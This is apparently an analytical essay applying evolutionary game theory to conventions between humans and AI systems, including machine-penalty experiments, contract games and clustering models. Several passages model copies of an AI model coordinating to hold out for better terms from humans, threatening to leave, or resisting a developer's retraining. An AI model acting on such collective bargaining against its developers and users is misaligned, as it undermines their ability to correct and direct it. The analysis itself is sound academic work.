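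*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review of the field, treats this "machine penalty" as a recurrent finding, though it concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation. For example, in a 2019 experiment with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Fatimah Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that bots were better than humans at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage once people knew they were bots.

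The penalty also differs between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), Karpus and colleagues compared Japan with the United States. Americans took advantage of cooperative machines more than of cooperative humans, while people in Japan treated the two much more alike. This is some evidence against the idea that the line between humans and machines is a natural focal point everywhere. Everyone can see the line, but cultures may differ in whether people use it to decide how to behave.

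*Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* (2023), by Kinga Makovi and colleagues, comes closest to testing focal points directly. They studied how much people trust someone who has helped or punished others, when some of those involved are machines. People earned different amounts of trust for following a norm depending on whether machines were involved, and the differences were related to how much participants thought others agreed about the norm. Telling participants how much people actually agreed reduced these differences under some conditions. If people hold back from cooperating with machines partly because they think everyone else does, an announcement could shift them to a different equilibrium without changing anyone's payoffs.

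Labels may matter less when nobody can single out the machine. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, a 2026 paper on group play, reports that group behaviour, not partner labels, predicts cooperation when feedback is anonymous and aggregate. Players see what the group did but not who did what, so they can't reward the humans and punish the machine. But in most arrangements that matter for exclusion, people know whom they are dealing with.

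These results all come from laboratories, where the machine usually has no use for its winnings. Taking money from it harms nobody, so participants who "exploit" it may just be treating it as a tool. The experiments are good evidence of what people do when they see a machine label, but weaker evidence of how they would treat an AI system that visibly wanted something and could stop cooperating if it didn't get it.

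### Players without a common background

Myerson's crown works only for people who know what crowns mean. In a society whose leaders carry a staff, the players might all name the person holding one, even if somebody else wore a crown. Humans and AI systems may lack such shared signs, and so may AI systems built by different companies.

Jesse Clifton analyses the second case in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020), treating developers as the players and the agents they release as their moves. Suppose two teams each train a population of agents to behave fairly, and each population settles into a stable and reasonable pattern. The two patterns will probably be different equilibria, and the results could be disastrous when agents from one population meet agents from the other. Testing each agent with copies of itself would not reveal the problem.

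Fairness is not enough to prevent this, because it can mean several things. In one of Clifton's examples, two players repeat a game in which each prefers a different outcome. If they alternate between the two outcomes, one player averages 1.75 and the other 0.5. To get equal payoffs, they would have to play one outcome twelve times for every seven of the other. Both schemes are fair in some sense, and an agent built to follow one could see an agent following the other as cheating.

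Agents can also clash because they misjudge each other's beliefs. Suppose that giving in to a threat would lower the target's payoff by 2, while suffering it would lower the payoff by 10 (again invented numbers). The target gives in only if it thinks there is at least a 20% chance that the threat is genuine. If the threatening agent believes that the target puts this chance at 50%, it will commit to the threat. But if the target actually puts the chance at 10%, the target will refuse and the threatening agent will carry out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If both had known that the target's estimate was 10%, the threat would have been pointless.

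Clifton's remedies all require the developers to coordinate in advance. They could build a single agent together, agree on a whole set of compatible agents, or at least agree on how their agents will bargain and form beliefs in the most dangerous encounters. A reader of the post objected that the underlying problem is just that agents don't know enough about their partners, and that discussing equilibria adds little. Even if that is right, someone still has to supply the missing knowledge, and humans usually manage without it by using focal points.

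*Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulates the stag hunt above with different kinds of players. Its "AI" agents learn by trial and error which action earns the most. Its simulated humans weigh losses more than twice as heavily as gains. Some also learn by trial and error, while others know the payoffs from the start and work out the other player's best reply. No real people or deployed AI models took part.

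When players had no memory of earlier rounds, most pairings settled on hunting the stag, including every pair of fully informed humans. Pairs of AI agents always settled on hares, for a payoff of 1 each instead of 3. When players could remember the last two rounds, AI agents drifted towards choosing stag and hare equally often, for an average payoff of 1.5. Agents of identical design missed the better equilibrium, so sharing a design does not guarantee that agents will expect each other to hunt the stag. With these payoffs, however, the two actions are equally good against a partner who chooses at random, so small details of the learning process could determine the result.

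The same simulations included a game in which both players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. The fully informed humans never adjusted to experience, so players who learned gave way to them, and they got their preferred outcome every time. When two of them played each other, both held out and got nothing. An AI system that adapts to whatever humans do could end up in the equilibrium humans prefer in the same way, without anyone having argued for it.

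Today's language models have more in common than Clifton's separately trained populations, because they learn from much the same human writing. They may have picked up human focal points from it, including equal division and the habit of putting people before machines. But Leibo and colleagues cite simulations in which groups of AI agents magnified small biases from their training into strong collective ones that were hard to foresee. Agents that deal mostly with one another could therefore settle on conventions that no human would find obvious.

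## Path dependence and the rare shift from one convention to another

A convention can outlast whatever first made it stand out, because what people did last time soon becomes a better guide to what they will do next. A process is path-dependent if its outcome depends on accidents along the way. Economists have worked out how accidents can fix a convention, how many people have to abandon it before the rest follow, and how long that might take.

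### How an early accident becomes a convention

Suppose humans and AI systems meet in random pairs, and each side chooses between two sets of terms. Under equal terms, both always help and average 2 each. Under exploiting terms, humans help only every second time, so the human averages 2.5 and the AI 0.5. If they choose different terms, cooperation breaks down and both get 0. The table lists the human payoff first, and the numbers are again invented.

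| | AI insists on equal terms | AI accepts exploiting terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Human offers equal terms** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Human offers exploiting terms** | 0, 0 | 2.5, 0.5 |

Economists call this a contract game. Both matching outcomes are equilibria, so each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other side to do. An AI does best by insisting on equal terms if more than 20% of humans offer them, because at 20% its two choices have the same expected payoff (2 × 0.2 = 0.5 × 0.8). A human does best by offering equal terms only if more than about 56% of AIs insist on them.

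Suppose nobody has any habits yet, and half of each side happens to choose equal terms. An AI should then insist on equal terms, because the share of humans choosing them is above the AIs' 20% threshold. A human should offer exploiting terms, because the share of AIs choosing equal terms is below the humans' 56% threshold. If the AIs adjust first, humans soon face a population that insists on equal terms and they give in, whereas the AIs give in if the humans adjust first. The outcome therefore depends on which side adjusts first, even though the payoffs and the starting point are the same.

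*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) shows that people can reach a convention without knowing much. Each player looks at an incomplete record of what others have done and makes the best reply to it. Small samples give early events a lot of influence. In the contract game, an AI that hears about four earlier humans will insist on equal terms if even one of them offered those terms, while a human who hears about four earlier AIs will offer equal terms only if at least three insisted on them. Once everyone in the record has chosen the same terms, every sample is the same, so nobody has a reason to try anything else.

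Technologies can become entrenched in a similar way. The economist Brian Arthur showed that a product with many users can be a better choice than a superior rival, because people know how to use it and others use it too. Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, extends the idea to people who rely on AI without checking its work. Each user may be acting sensibly, but together they lower the standards of evidence that everyone depends on. If the model is right, a society that relies on AI might find it hard to go back to neglect. But the model does not cover how humans and AI divide the gains, so AI could still be getting a payoff of either 2 or 0.5.

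### Why visible groups end up with unequal shares

In a population with no visible groups, chance usually leads to fair conventions. O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, explains this with a game in which two people divide 10 units. Each demands 3, 5 or 7, and if the demands add up to more than 10, both get nothing. When people copy whatever works, they usually all end up demanding 5. The other stable outcome is a mixture in which some people demand 3 and others demand 7. Everyone then averages 3 instead of 5, because two people who demand 3 leave 4 units unclaimed and two who demand 7 get nothing.

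Unequal division loses this disadvantage when people can see which group others belong to. If greens always demand 7 from yellows, and yellows always demand 3 from greens, their demands never clash and they waste nothing. A yellow who asks for 5 gets nothing, so yellows have no reason to ask for more. The colours can be irrelevant to the work. Greens can do this while treating one another fairly, which is exclusion as defined at the start.

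*The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Young, Epstein and Axtell, 2000) simulates this process. According to O'Connor, its agents meet at random, remember what earlier partners demanded, and make the demand that would have done best against that history. Two groups most often arrive at equal division, but they also regularly arrive at a division that gives one group more. Young and colleagues emphasise that the expectations behind such a division can come from purely random events and still perpetuate themselves for a long time. In the simple models of *Inequity and Inequality in the Emergence of Conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019), rewards out of proportion to people's contributions are much more likely to emerge than proportionate ones.

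How fast each side learns also matters. Justin Bruner studied groups of different sizes playing a demand game. Members of the smaller group meet outsiders more often, so they learn sooner how to deal with them. O'Connor reports that the smaller group often ends up worse off, because it quickly learns to make safe, low demands and the larger group then learns to take advantage of this.

Whether learning fast helps depends on which demands yield more at first. Suppose the possible demands are 4, 5 and 6, and a partner is equally likely to make any of them. Demanding 4 always succeeds and yields 4, while demanding 5 yields 3.3 on average and demanding 6 yields 2. A fast learner therefore soon accommodates its partner by demanding 4. In the contract game, if half of each side chooses equal terms, an AI averages 1 by insisting on equality and 0.25 by giving in, so learning fast helps it.

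Applying this to AI is an inference, but a model that talks to thousands of people a day meets humans much more often than any one human meets it. If it learns from those meetings, it may be the fast learner even where AI systems outnumber people. Whether that helps AI would depend on which demands happened to succeed early.

Unequal conventions also need groups that people can recognise and cannot leave. O'Connor describes models in which agents can change their group markers. Those doing badly join the other group, which makes the unequal convention impossible. Unfairness is also less likely to develop when people often mistake one group for the other. An AI system can't become human, but it can often pass for human online. A law requiring AI systems to identify themselves would therefore supply the marker that an unequal convention needs.

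### How many mistakes it takes

If players always made the best reply, a population would never leave a convention. Two 1993 papers in *Econometrica*, one by Young and the other by Mailath, Kandori and Rob, allowed for occasional mistakes. In the second, *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, strategies spread when they do well, and mutations keep disturbing the process. In a working-paper version of *The Evolution of Conventions*, Young describes a society that occasionally switches from one convention to another when enough people make the same mistake.

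The likelihood of a switch between conventions depends on how many mistakes it requires. If each player errs independently with a small probability ε, the chance that k particular players err together is εᵏ. When ε is 1%, that chance is 10⁻⁴⁰ for 20 players and 10⁻⁹⁰ for 45. As mistakes become rarer, the ratio between the two chances grows without limit, so a population spends almost all its time in the convention that takes more mistakes to leave, which is called the stochastically stable convention.

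Suppose 100 of Hume's farmers pair up at random each season for a long series of harvests. Each farmer either helps until the other refuses or never helps. With a discount factor of δ, helping is the better plan if more than a share (1 − δ)/(2δ) of the farmers follow it. When δ is 0.9, this share is about 5.6%, so six farmers who try helping can end a convention of refusal. Ending a convention of helping would take about 95 farmers refusing, so helping is stochastically stable.

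Less patient farmers fare worse. When δ is 0.4, mutual help is still an equilibrium, since δ is above 1/3. But helping is now the better plan only if more than 75% of farmers follow it. Slightly more than 25 refusals are enough to end the good convention, while more than 75 farmers have to start helping to end the bad one. In the long run these farmers refuse, although they would all be better off helping.

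Both papers' results fit a general rule for symmetric two-by-two games with two such conventions. Mistakes select the risk-dominant action, which is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to take either action. The farmers' risk-dominant action is helping if δ is above 1/2 and refusing if it is below. Cooperation is therefore possible once δ reaches 1/3, but it prevails only if δ is above 1/2.

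Neglect between humans and AI has the same payoffs as refusal between farmers, so patient players should be able to leave it almost as easily. Exploitation is harder to end because humans lose by leaving it. In the contract game, either side's mistakes can cause a switch in either direction:

| Switch | Mistake that causes it | Share of that side needed |
|---|---|---|
| From exploitation to equality | Humans offer equal terms | 20% |
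| From exploitation to equality | AIs insist on equal terms | 56% |
| From equality to exploitation | AIs accept less | 44% |
| From equality to exploitation | Humans demand more | 80% |

For example, if a share p of AIs insist on equal terms, humans get 2p by offering equal terms and 2.5(1 − p) by not offering them. These payoffs are equal when p = 2.5/4.5, or about 56%.

With 100 on each side and all mistakes equally likely, the easiest way out of exploitation takes about 20 mistakes and the easiest way out of equality takes about 45, so equality is stochastically stable. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, give a shortcut for equal-sized groups, which is to pick the convention whose two payoffs have the larger product. Here that product is 2 × 2 = 4 for equality and 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 for exploitation. Young proved a related theorem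 in 1998, that evolution favours efficient and relatively equal contracts.

This result is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on the relative numbers of AIs and humans. If there were fewer than 45 AIs for every 100 humans, 44% of the AIs would be a smaller number than 20% of the humans, and exploitation would be stochastically stable. The result also depends on humans and AIs making mistakes against their own interests. Exploitation ends because humans accidentally offer to take less, and equality ends because AIs accidentally accept less. Hwang and colleagues point out that conventions have rarely changed this way in history.

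### Deviations that serve one's own side

In *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010) argue that people who break with a convention usually do so on purpose, as workers do when they strike for better pay. In their model, players deviate only towards terms that would leave them better off if everyone adopted them.

In the contract game, this leaves one way out of each convention. Exploitation ends if 56% of AIs insist on equal terms, and equality ends if 80% of humans demand more. With 100 on each side, ending exploitation takes fewer deviators (56 rather than 80), so equality is still the convention selected.

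The result changes if AIs are more numerous. With 200 AIs and 100 humans, ending exploitation takes 112 AIs, while ending equality still takes only about 80 humans. In general, exploitation is stochastically stable if

0.556 × (number of AIs) > 0.8 × (number of humans)

which holds when AIs outnumber humans by more than about 1.44 to 1. Hwang and colleagues derive a general formula for this ratio, and these payoffs give the same 1.44 when put into it.

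Larger groups are at a disadvantage here because everyone deviates independently. Ten tossed coins come up at least 80% heads about once in 18 tries, but a thousand essentially never do. Similarly, members of a small elite are more likely than members of a large underclass to happen to push for better terms all at once. Hwang and colleagues stress that this disadvantage is different from the familiar tendency of people in large groups to leave the work to others. It is also unrelated to a large supply of labour lowering wages.

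Someone who sees only a few members of the other side can also give in too soon, by mistaking a handful of deviations for a general change. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this helped to preserve unequal gender norms, because men who moved around in public saw how many women behaved, while women at home saw few men. Human institutions may have the same advantage over AI systems. A company can examine millions of its model's conversations, but the model may have access only to its current conversation.

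However, exploitation also depends on humans almost never offering equal terms. In Hwang and colleagues' model, players deviate in their own side's interest with probability ε and against it with probability ε^ι. At ι = 1 the two are equally likely, and a higher ι makes selfless deviations rarer. When AIs are at least as numerous as humans, exploitation can be stochastically stable in this contract game only if ι is above about 4, because exploitation ends if 20% of humans offer equal terms, while equality ends only if 80% demand more. With an ε of 5%, an ι of 4 means that a human offers equal terms about once in 160,000 rounds.

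People in experiments seem to be less selfish than that. Hwang and colleagues cite a study by Lim and Neary, whose subjects departed from their best reply 20.85% of the time when that reply led to the outcome they liked less, and 2.25% of the time when it led to the one they preferred. If we treat those rates as ε and ε^ι, ι is about 2.4, and equality prevails in the contract game no matter how many AIs there are. This is a rough calculation from one experiment in which people dealt with other people. The machine penalty described earlier gives some reason to expect less generosity towards AI.

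Self-interested deviation can also favour a very unequal contract if the contract is productive enough. Naidu and colleagues give an example with three possible contracts, which pay the two sides 5 and 60, 12 and 20, or 36 and 1. If all mistakes are equally likely, two groups of the same size end up with 12 and 20. If people deviate only in their own interest, they end up with 5 and 60, because that contract has the largest product of payoffs. In the contract game with equal numbers, exploitation would win if it were worth more than 8 to humans instead of 2.5.

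The rule for mistakes therefore matters a great deal, and economists have tried several. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* combines self-interested deviation with a rule under which people make a mistake less often the more it would reduce their payoff. In experiments the paper reports, people's deviations followed this pattern. With such deviations, the most egalitarian contract is selected. In the contract game, this rule and the two that Naidu and colleagues compare all lead to equality when the two sides are the same size.

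Bergin and Lipman proved in 1996 that mistakes can select any stable state, given suitably chosen error rates. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) calls this a kind of folk theorem for stochastic stability. Anyone using these models to predict how humans will treat AI therefore needs evidence about how each side departs from a convention.

### How long the wait is, and what copies change

Stochastic stability describes what happens in the very long run, which can be too long to matter. Suppose 100 AIs live under exploitation and each insists on equal terms in 5% of rounds, independently of the others. The probability that at least 56 do so in the same round is about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The average wait is on the order of 10⁴⁵ rounds, which is far longer than the age of the universe even at one round per second. Over any realistic period, the convention that history happened to produce would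 stay in place, whether or not it was stochastically stable.

These waits are so long because everyone errs independently and watches the whole population. They are shorter when people respond mainly to their neighbours and a change can spread step by step. Hwang and colleagues note that real acts of defiance are also likely to be correlated, although they leave this out of their basic model.

AI systems' behavior could be correlated to an extent that human behavior never is. This is an inference from the model, since none of these papers is about AI. Copies of one AI model share the same weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anything that leads one copy to insist on equal terms may lead the others to do so too. If all 100 AIs are copies that deviate together 5% of the time, the average wait for a joint deviation is 20 rounds. The table also includes an intermediate case.

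| How the 100 AIs deviate | What has to coincide | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 56 of 100 AIs | About 10⁴⁵ rounds |
| As ten models with ten copies each | 6 of 10 models | About 360,000 rounds |
| As copies of a single model | One deviation | 20 rounds |

If a round lasts a day, the wait is about a thousand years with ten models and less than three weeks with one. These figures assume that the AIs keep insisting until humans have had time to respond. They also assume that copies of a model behave identically, which is an extreme case, since the same model can act differently when given different instructions.

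Copying also removes the disadvantage of being numerous. In the model, a shift depends on how many independent decisions have to coincide. If 1,000 AIs are copies of ten models, ending exploitation takes six independent decisions, fewer than the 80 humans it takes to end equality in a population of 100. The ratio of 1.44 to 1 therefore applies to independent decision-makers, and a million copies of one model may count as one decision-maker.

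Copies of a model can also give in together. If a developer releases an update that makes its model more accommodating, and that model accounts for more than 44% of all AIs, the update alone could shift the convention from equality to exploitation. The developer could also retrain a model that had begun to insist on better terms. In that case the player is the developer, and the model's copies increase the developer's power.

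The human side can be just as concentrated. If one company sets the terms for more than 80% of human dealings with AI, it can end the convention of equality by itself. If each side had a single decision-maker who pushed for better terms in 5% of rounds, the population would switch back and forth between the conventions, spending about half its time in each.

### Conventions that lasted, and some that people overturned

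Farm contracts in Illinois show how custom can hold terms in place. H. Peyton Young and Mary Burke studied how landlords and tenants divided the crop. If each pair had bargained from scratch, the shares should have varied with soil quality. Instead, most contracts used a few simple fractions, such as half each. Hwang and colleagues quote Young and Burke's description of regions with nearly uniform terms and sudden jumps at the boundaries. Path dependence would produce this pattern, but simple fractions are also focal points, so the pattern can't separate the two explanations.

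Hwang and colleagues find evidence in the end of English serfdom that people deviate from conventions out of self-interest. The Black Death of 1349 killed up to half the population in some places, but serfdom mostly declined a generation later, and no law ever abolished it. Records from the village of Holywell-cum-Needingworth show 21 refusals to perform labour services between 1288 and 1339, and 191 between 1353 and 1403. Lords gradually conceded and accepted cash rents.

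This fits the model, because with fewer peasants it took fewer refusals to reach the critical share. But the plague also made labour scarcer, so peasants could get better terms elsewhere. Hwang and colleagues argue that scarcity alone can't explain why so many customs changed at once, since lords could have adjusted individual payments instead. Their account is plausible, but they fitted it to events after the fact.

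In the American South, Black Americans similarly rejected segregation through boycotts and sit-ins, and white citizens in more than 100 cities desegregated lunch counters within a year of the first sit-in, well before the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In South Africa, the share of black production workers in manufacturing rose sharply between 1974 and 1980, after a wave of strikes and long before the negotiations that ended apartheid.

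Hwang and colleagues describe these challenges as at best loosely coordinated. Even loose coordination may have been essential, because the waits calculated above are too long for thousands of people to have deviated independently by chance. People who joined a strike or a sit-in knew that others were joining too, and in this respect they were more like the copies than the independent AIs. In the model of employers and workers in the published version of the paper, Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2024), an unequal wage convention persists despite the workers' own uncoordinated deviations.

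The contract game leaves out the punishment seen in the historical cases. People who defied segregation risked violence, while an AI that insists on equal terms too early gets 0, the same as the human it deals with. Suppose instead that humans respond with a penalty that leaves the AI with −1. Equality then ends once 57% of humans demand more, down from 80%. Ending exploitation still takes 56% of AIs insisting on equal terms, because that figure depends on the human payoffs, so a modest penalty removes almost all of equality's advantage. If everyone deviates only in their own interest, exploitation now prevails once AIs outnumber humans by about 1.03 to 1.

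The end of footbinding in China, after about a thousand years, shows how people can arrange to abandon a convention together. In a 1996 article, Gerry Mackie explained footbinding as a convention of the marriage market. Families bound their daughters' feet because other families expected it of a bride, so a family that stopped alone would have harmed its daughter's prospects. Reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. This gave daughters with natural feet a pool of husbands. Mackie cites figures from Tinghsien, a rural area south of Beijing, where 99% of girls had bound feet in 1889 and practically none did by 1919. Reformers and governments were also campaigning against footbinding, so the pledges may not fully explain the decline.

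Damon Centola and colleagues tested tipping in a 2018 experiment. They put people in online groups of 20 to 30, repeatedly paired them to name a picture, and paid them when they chose the same name. After each group had settled on a name, the experimenters' confederates began insisting on a different one. Confederates who made up less than about 25% of the group failed to change the name, while larger minorities generally won over the rest.

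A quarter is well below the half that would be needed if people chose between two equally good names based on what the whole group was doing. People in the experiment saw only their own recent partners, so some met several confederates in a row and switched, which added to the minority. Committed people who keep insisting can therefore achieve more than the same number of people making a mistake once. But nobody in the experiment lost anything by changing names, whereas humans would lose 0.5 a round by moving from exploitative terms to equal ones, so the 25% figure is probably too low for a convention that benefits one side.

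Language models can form conventions in the same way. Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues (2025) had groups of AI agents play a similar naming game, in which each agent remembered only its own recent rounds. The groups settled on shared names without central direction. They also developed collective preferences for certain names even when individual agents had none, so the outcome wasn't purely luck. A committed minority could again overturn the convention, but the size it needed varied with the model and the name. All the players were AI agents who gained equally from any match, so the study didn't test whether such agents would hold out together for better terms from humans.

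## Whether clusters of cooperators can break exclusion

A convention that excludes AI may not break down until a large part of the population deviates at once, which can take a very long time. A much smaller group can break it if its members deal mostly with one another, because they gain from cooperating without waiting for everyone else. Such clustering works well against neglect but fails against exploitation unless AI systems have some further advantage. It can also produce groups that cooperate only with their own kind.

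### Why a cluster succeeds where one cooperator fails

In 1981 the political scientist Robert Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton asked how cooperation could start in a population where nobody cooperates. They used a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. After each round the same two players meet again with probability 0.9, which has the same effect as a discount factor δ of 0.9.

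Their cooperators play tit for tat, cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's last move. Against a defector, they lose out once and then defect too. The table lists the total payoff the player on the left expects from a whole relationship.

| | Meets a reciprocator | Meets a defector |
|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator** | 30 | 9 |
| **Defector** | 14 | 10 |

In a population of defectors everyone gets 10, so a lone reciprocator, who gets 9, dies out. But if several reciprocators arrive together and meet one another in a share p of their encounters, each averages 30p + 9(1 − p), which is more than 10 when p is above 1/21, or just under 5%. The defectors still get about 10, because the group is so small that most of them never meet a member.

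The 5% is a share of encounters, so the group can be a tiny part of the population. A hundred reciprocators in a city of a million would do well if 5% of each one's dealings were with others in the group. They don't have to recognise one another in advance, but something has to bring them together, such as living or working in the same place.

Defectors cannot return by arriving in a cluster, because clustering helps only strategies that do well against themselves. Once everybody reciprocates, everybody gets 30 from each encounter. A lone defector gets 14, and defectors in a cluster do even worse because they get only 10 when they meet one another.

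The harvest game has the same threshold when δ is 0.9. Two reciprocators each get 2 a round, for a discounted total of 20. A reciprocator who meets a refuser loses 1 in the first round and gets nothing after that, while refusers get 0 from one another. Reciprocators therefore do better if 20p − (1 − p) > 0, which means p above 1/21.

For other values of δ, the threshold is (1 − δ)/(3 − δ). Clustering makes the most difference to impatient players. When the farmers' δ was 0.4, more than 75% of the whole population had to start helping before helping became worthwhile, but farmers in a cluster only have to meet one another in about 23% of their encounters.

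### Fair partners inside a society that excludes AI

Suppose a society neglects AI, but a few humans and AI systems begin to reciprocate, such as the staff of one firm and the AI agents they work with every day. All humans still help one another, so only the dealings between humans and AI matter to the comparison. Outsiders get 0 from those dealings and members get 20p − (1 − p), so members do better than outsiders once p exceeds 1/21. Human and AI members get the same payoffs, so both want to stay, and outsiders who copy successful neighbours will join them.

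Sanctions raise the threshold. Suppose other humans' punishment takes a total of 10 from each member, half the value of a lasting partnership with another human. Members then need 20p − (1 − p) − 10 > 0, or p above 11/21, which is about 52%. Using the earlier numbers for an embargo, full shunning from the next round onwards would take 18 from a human member and raise the threshold to about 90%. No cluster can survive sanctions of 20 or more.

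However, human members can go on helping one another while everyone else shuns them. If a share p of a human member's dealings with other humans is also inside the cluster, the member loses only 10(1 − p) to sanctions, so the loss shrinks as the group keeps more to itself. This lowers the threshold for humans from 52% to 11/31, or about 35%.

Exploitation is much harder to undermine. If AI always helps and humans help every second time, a human averages 2.5 a round and gets about 25 from the relationship, compared with 20 from equal cooperation. A human would lose by joining the cluster even if they met only fair AIs, so humans have no incentive to join at any value of p. The numbers in the table are illustrative and assume δ = 0.9.

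| Society around the cluster | What a human outsider gets from a relationship with AI | How often human members must meet AI members |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect without sanctions | 0 | 4.8% of encounters |
| Neglect, with sanctions of 10 that spare dealings between members | 0 | 35% |
| Neglect, with sanctions of 10 in full | 0 | 52% |
| Neglect, with sanctions of 18 in full | 0 | 90% |
| Exploitation without sanctions | 25 | No share is enough |

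AIs would have reason to join the cluster if more than a quarter of their encounters there were with fair humans. In the contract game, where both sides get 0 if they want different terms, an exploited AI gets 5 from a relationship, while a member of the cluster would get 20p, where p is the share of its encounters that are with fair humans. But humans who cared only about their own payoffs would not join.

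Choosing partners could change this. Suppose that in each round an exploited AI has some chance of leaving for a fair human, and that the human it leaves can't replace it. Exploitation gives the human 2.5 a round and a fair relationship gives 2, but if the chance of leaving is above about 2.8% a round, exploitation is worth less overall than the 20 a fair relationship is worth. If exploiters can easily find another AI, they lose nothing when one leaves. The threat of leaving therefore depends on how many AIs would rather go without a partner than accept bad terms, and on whether leaving gets them anything better.

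AIs could also work better for people who treat them fairly. If their help were worth 3.5 to a fair partner instead of 3, a fair human would get 2.5 a round, as much as an exploiter. If it were worth more than 3.5, humans would do better by joining the cluster. Even if the extra effort raised the AI's loss from 1 to 2.4, it would still gain by moving to a fair partner, getting 0.6 a round instead of 0.5.

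An AI that owned something could pay an exploiting human to help more often. Each time the human refuses to help, the human saves 1 and the AI misses out on 3. Over two rounds, the AI could pay the human anything between 1 and 3 to help in the second round as well, and both would do better than under exploitation. The payment has to be something both can use, such as money or computing power, but AI systems can't legally own either.

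Equality is just as safe from a cluster of exploiters. Humans in an equal society would gain by joining AIs that accepted exploiting terms, but an AI that already gets 20 has no reason to accept 5. A cluster of humans and AIs has to make both sides better off, and neither exploitation nor equality leaves enough surplus for that unless the AI can pay or work better.

### Clusters that cooperate only with their own kind

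The clusters described so far help humans and AIs who judge partners by their behaviour, but clustering can also favour agents who judge partners by the group they belong to. In 2006 Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod published a simulation of ethnocentrism, the tendency to cooperate with one's own group and not with others.

Their agents live on a grid of 50 by 50 squares and deal only with their four immediate neighbours. Each agent has one of four colours and inherits two rules, one for neighbours of its own colour and one for everybody else. Each rule is either "help" or "refuse", so there are four possible strategies. An agent starts each round with a 12% chance of having a child. Helping a neighbour lowers this chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3, the same ratio as in the harvest game. Children live next to their parents, and each inherited trait has a 0.5% chance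 of mutating. Every agent has a 10% chance of dying each round.

After 2,000 rounds, about three-quarters of the agents helped their own colour and refused everyone else. If the strategies had spread by chance alone, the figure would have been a quarter. The agents have no memory, so they can't reciprocate, and colour predicts behaviour only through common descent. Helping only one's own colour wins because it keeps the benefits of help inside the cluster, not because anyone gains from harming another colour.

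The result is discouraging for attempts to break exclusion. Humans who help humans and refuse AI follow the strategy that wins on the grid, as do copies of one AI model that help only each other. This comparison is an inference, since the simulation contains neither humans nor AI.

Later work shows that the colours matter less to cooperation than they seem to. Kaznatcheev and Shultz (2011) found that cooperation in the model comes from children living close to their parents. In their simulations, colours can help to maintain cooperation but don't create it. Bausch (2015), in *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, found that agents cooperate even more when the model has no groups, and that small changes to where children live greatly affect how often ethnocentric behaviour appears. In his view, the important factor is that agents are very likely to meet close relatives.

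Reruns of the model support this. On the grid without colours, about 80% of agents were cooperators. When agents had colours but met at random, only 10% to 23% favoured their own colour, depending on how many encounters they had in a round. On the grid, 89% of same-colour neighbours were relatives. When some agents could recognise relatives directly, those who helped only relatives came to make up about three-quarters of the population, and those who went by colour made up a sixth.

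The original researchers had drawn the same connection in *Altruism via Kin-Selection Strategies That Rely on Arbitrary Tags* (Axelrod, Hammond and Grafen, 2004), which treated helping those with the same marker as a form of kin selection, in which a gene for helping spreads because relatives carry it too. For agents without memory, helping benefits the helper only if helpers receive help much more often than refusers do. If helping takes 1 from the helper and gives the recipient 3, the gap between those two rates must exceed one encounter in three. Families living side by side can reach that gap, which is usually too large for strangers in a city. Reciprocators with a δ of 0.9 need less than a sixth as much clustering.

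This weakens the model as a prediction about humans, who deal with many people they aren't related to. It may fit AI systems better, because copies of an AI model are as closely related as the clones on Hammond and Axelrod's grid, and a company that runs thousands of them together can easily have them interact mostly with one another. But humans and AIs have no common ancestors, so only some form of reciprocity, not clustering by descent, can favour cooperation between them.

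In *Implications of Reciprocity in the Evolution of Ethnocentrism and Cooperation*, Feng added reciprocity to Hammond and Axelrod's model. Ethnocentrism still dominated, but agents who helped their own group and reciprocated with outsiders were more common than agents who helped everybody. In dealings between humans and AI, this strategy would mean helping fellow humans whatever they do and helping an AI system for as long as it helps back. AI systems would be included, but on stricter terms than humans offer one another. People may accept this more easily than treating AI systems exactly like humans, because it doesn't change their loyalty to other humans.

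### Why no equilibrium is safe for ever

A population of reciprocators can resist a cluster of defectors but still be vulnerable to a slower process. While everybody helps, unconditional helpers can become more common by chance, like the tolerant members in Choi and Huhh's group game. With δ at 0.9, a refuser gets 30 from an unconditional helper and 3 from a reciprocator, while everybody else gets 20, so refusers can invade once unconditional helpers make up more than about 63% of the population.

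Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, proved that every pure strategy, meaning one that leaves nothing to chance, has this weakness. When a population follows one, other strategies can match it as long as everyone behaves as usual and do better than it when some unusual third strategy appears.

Tit for tat has this problem with a more forgiving version of itself, which refuses only after two refusals in a row. The two versions always help each other, so they do equally well together. The forgiving version does better once the population includes a few suspicious agents, who refuse in the first round and then copy the other player. Tit for tat retaliates against a suspicious agent, and the two take turns helping for the rest of the relationship, which is worth about 8.9 to the tit-for-tat player in the harvest game.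 The forgiving version overlooks the first refusal and gets help in every later round, which is worth 17. Tit for tat therefore becomes less common relative to the forgiving version, although nobody has exploited it.

Julián García and Matthijs van Veelen extended the argument in 2016. They showed that in repeated games like this one, if another round is likely enough, some harmless variant can always drift into a population at equilibrium and give a second variant an advantage. This two-step process, which they call an indirect invasion, can move a population out of any equilibrium, including a bad one.

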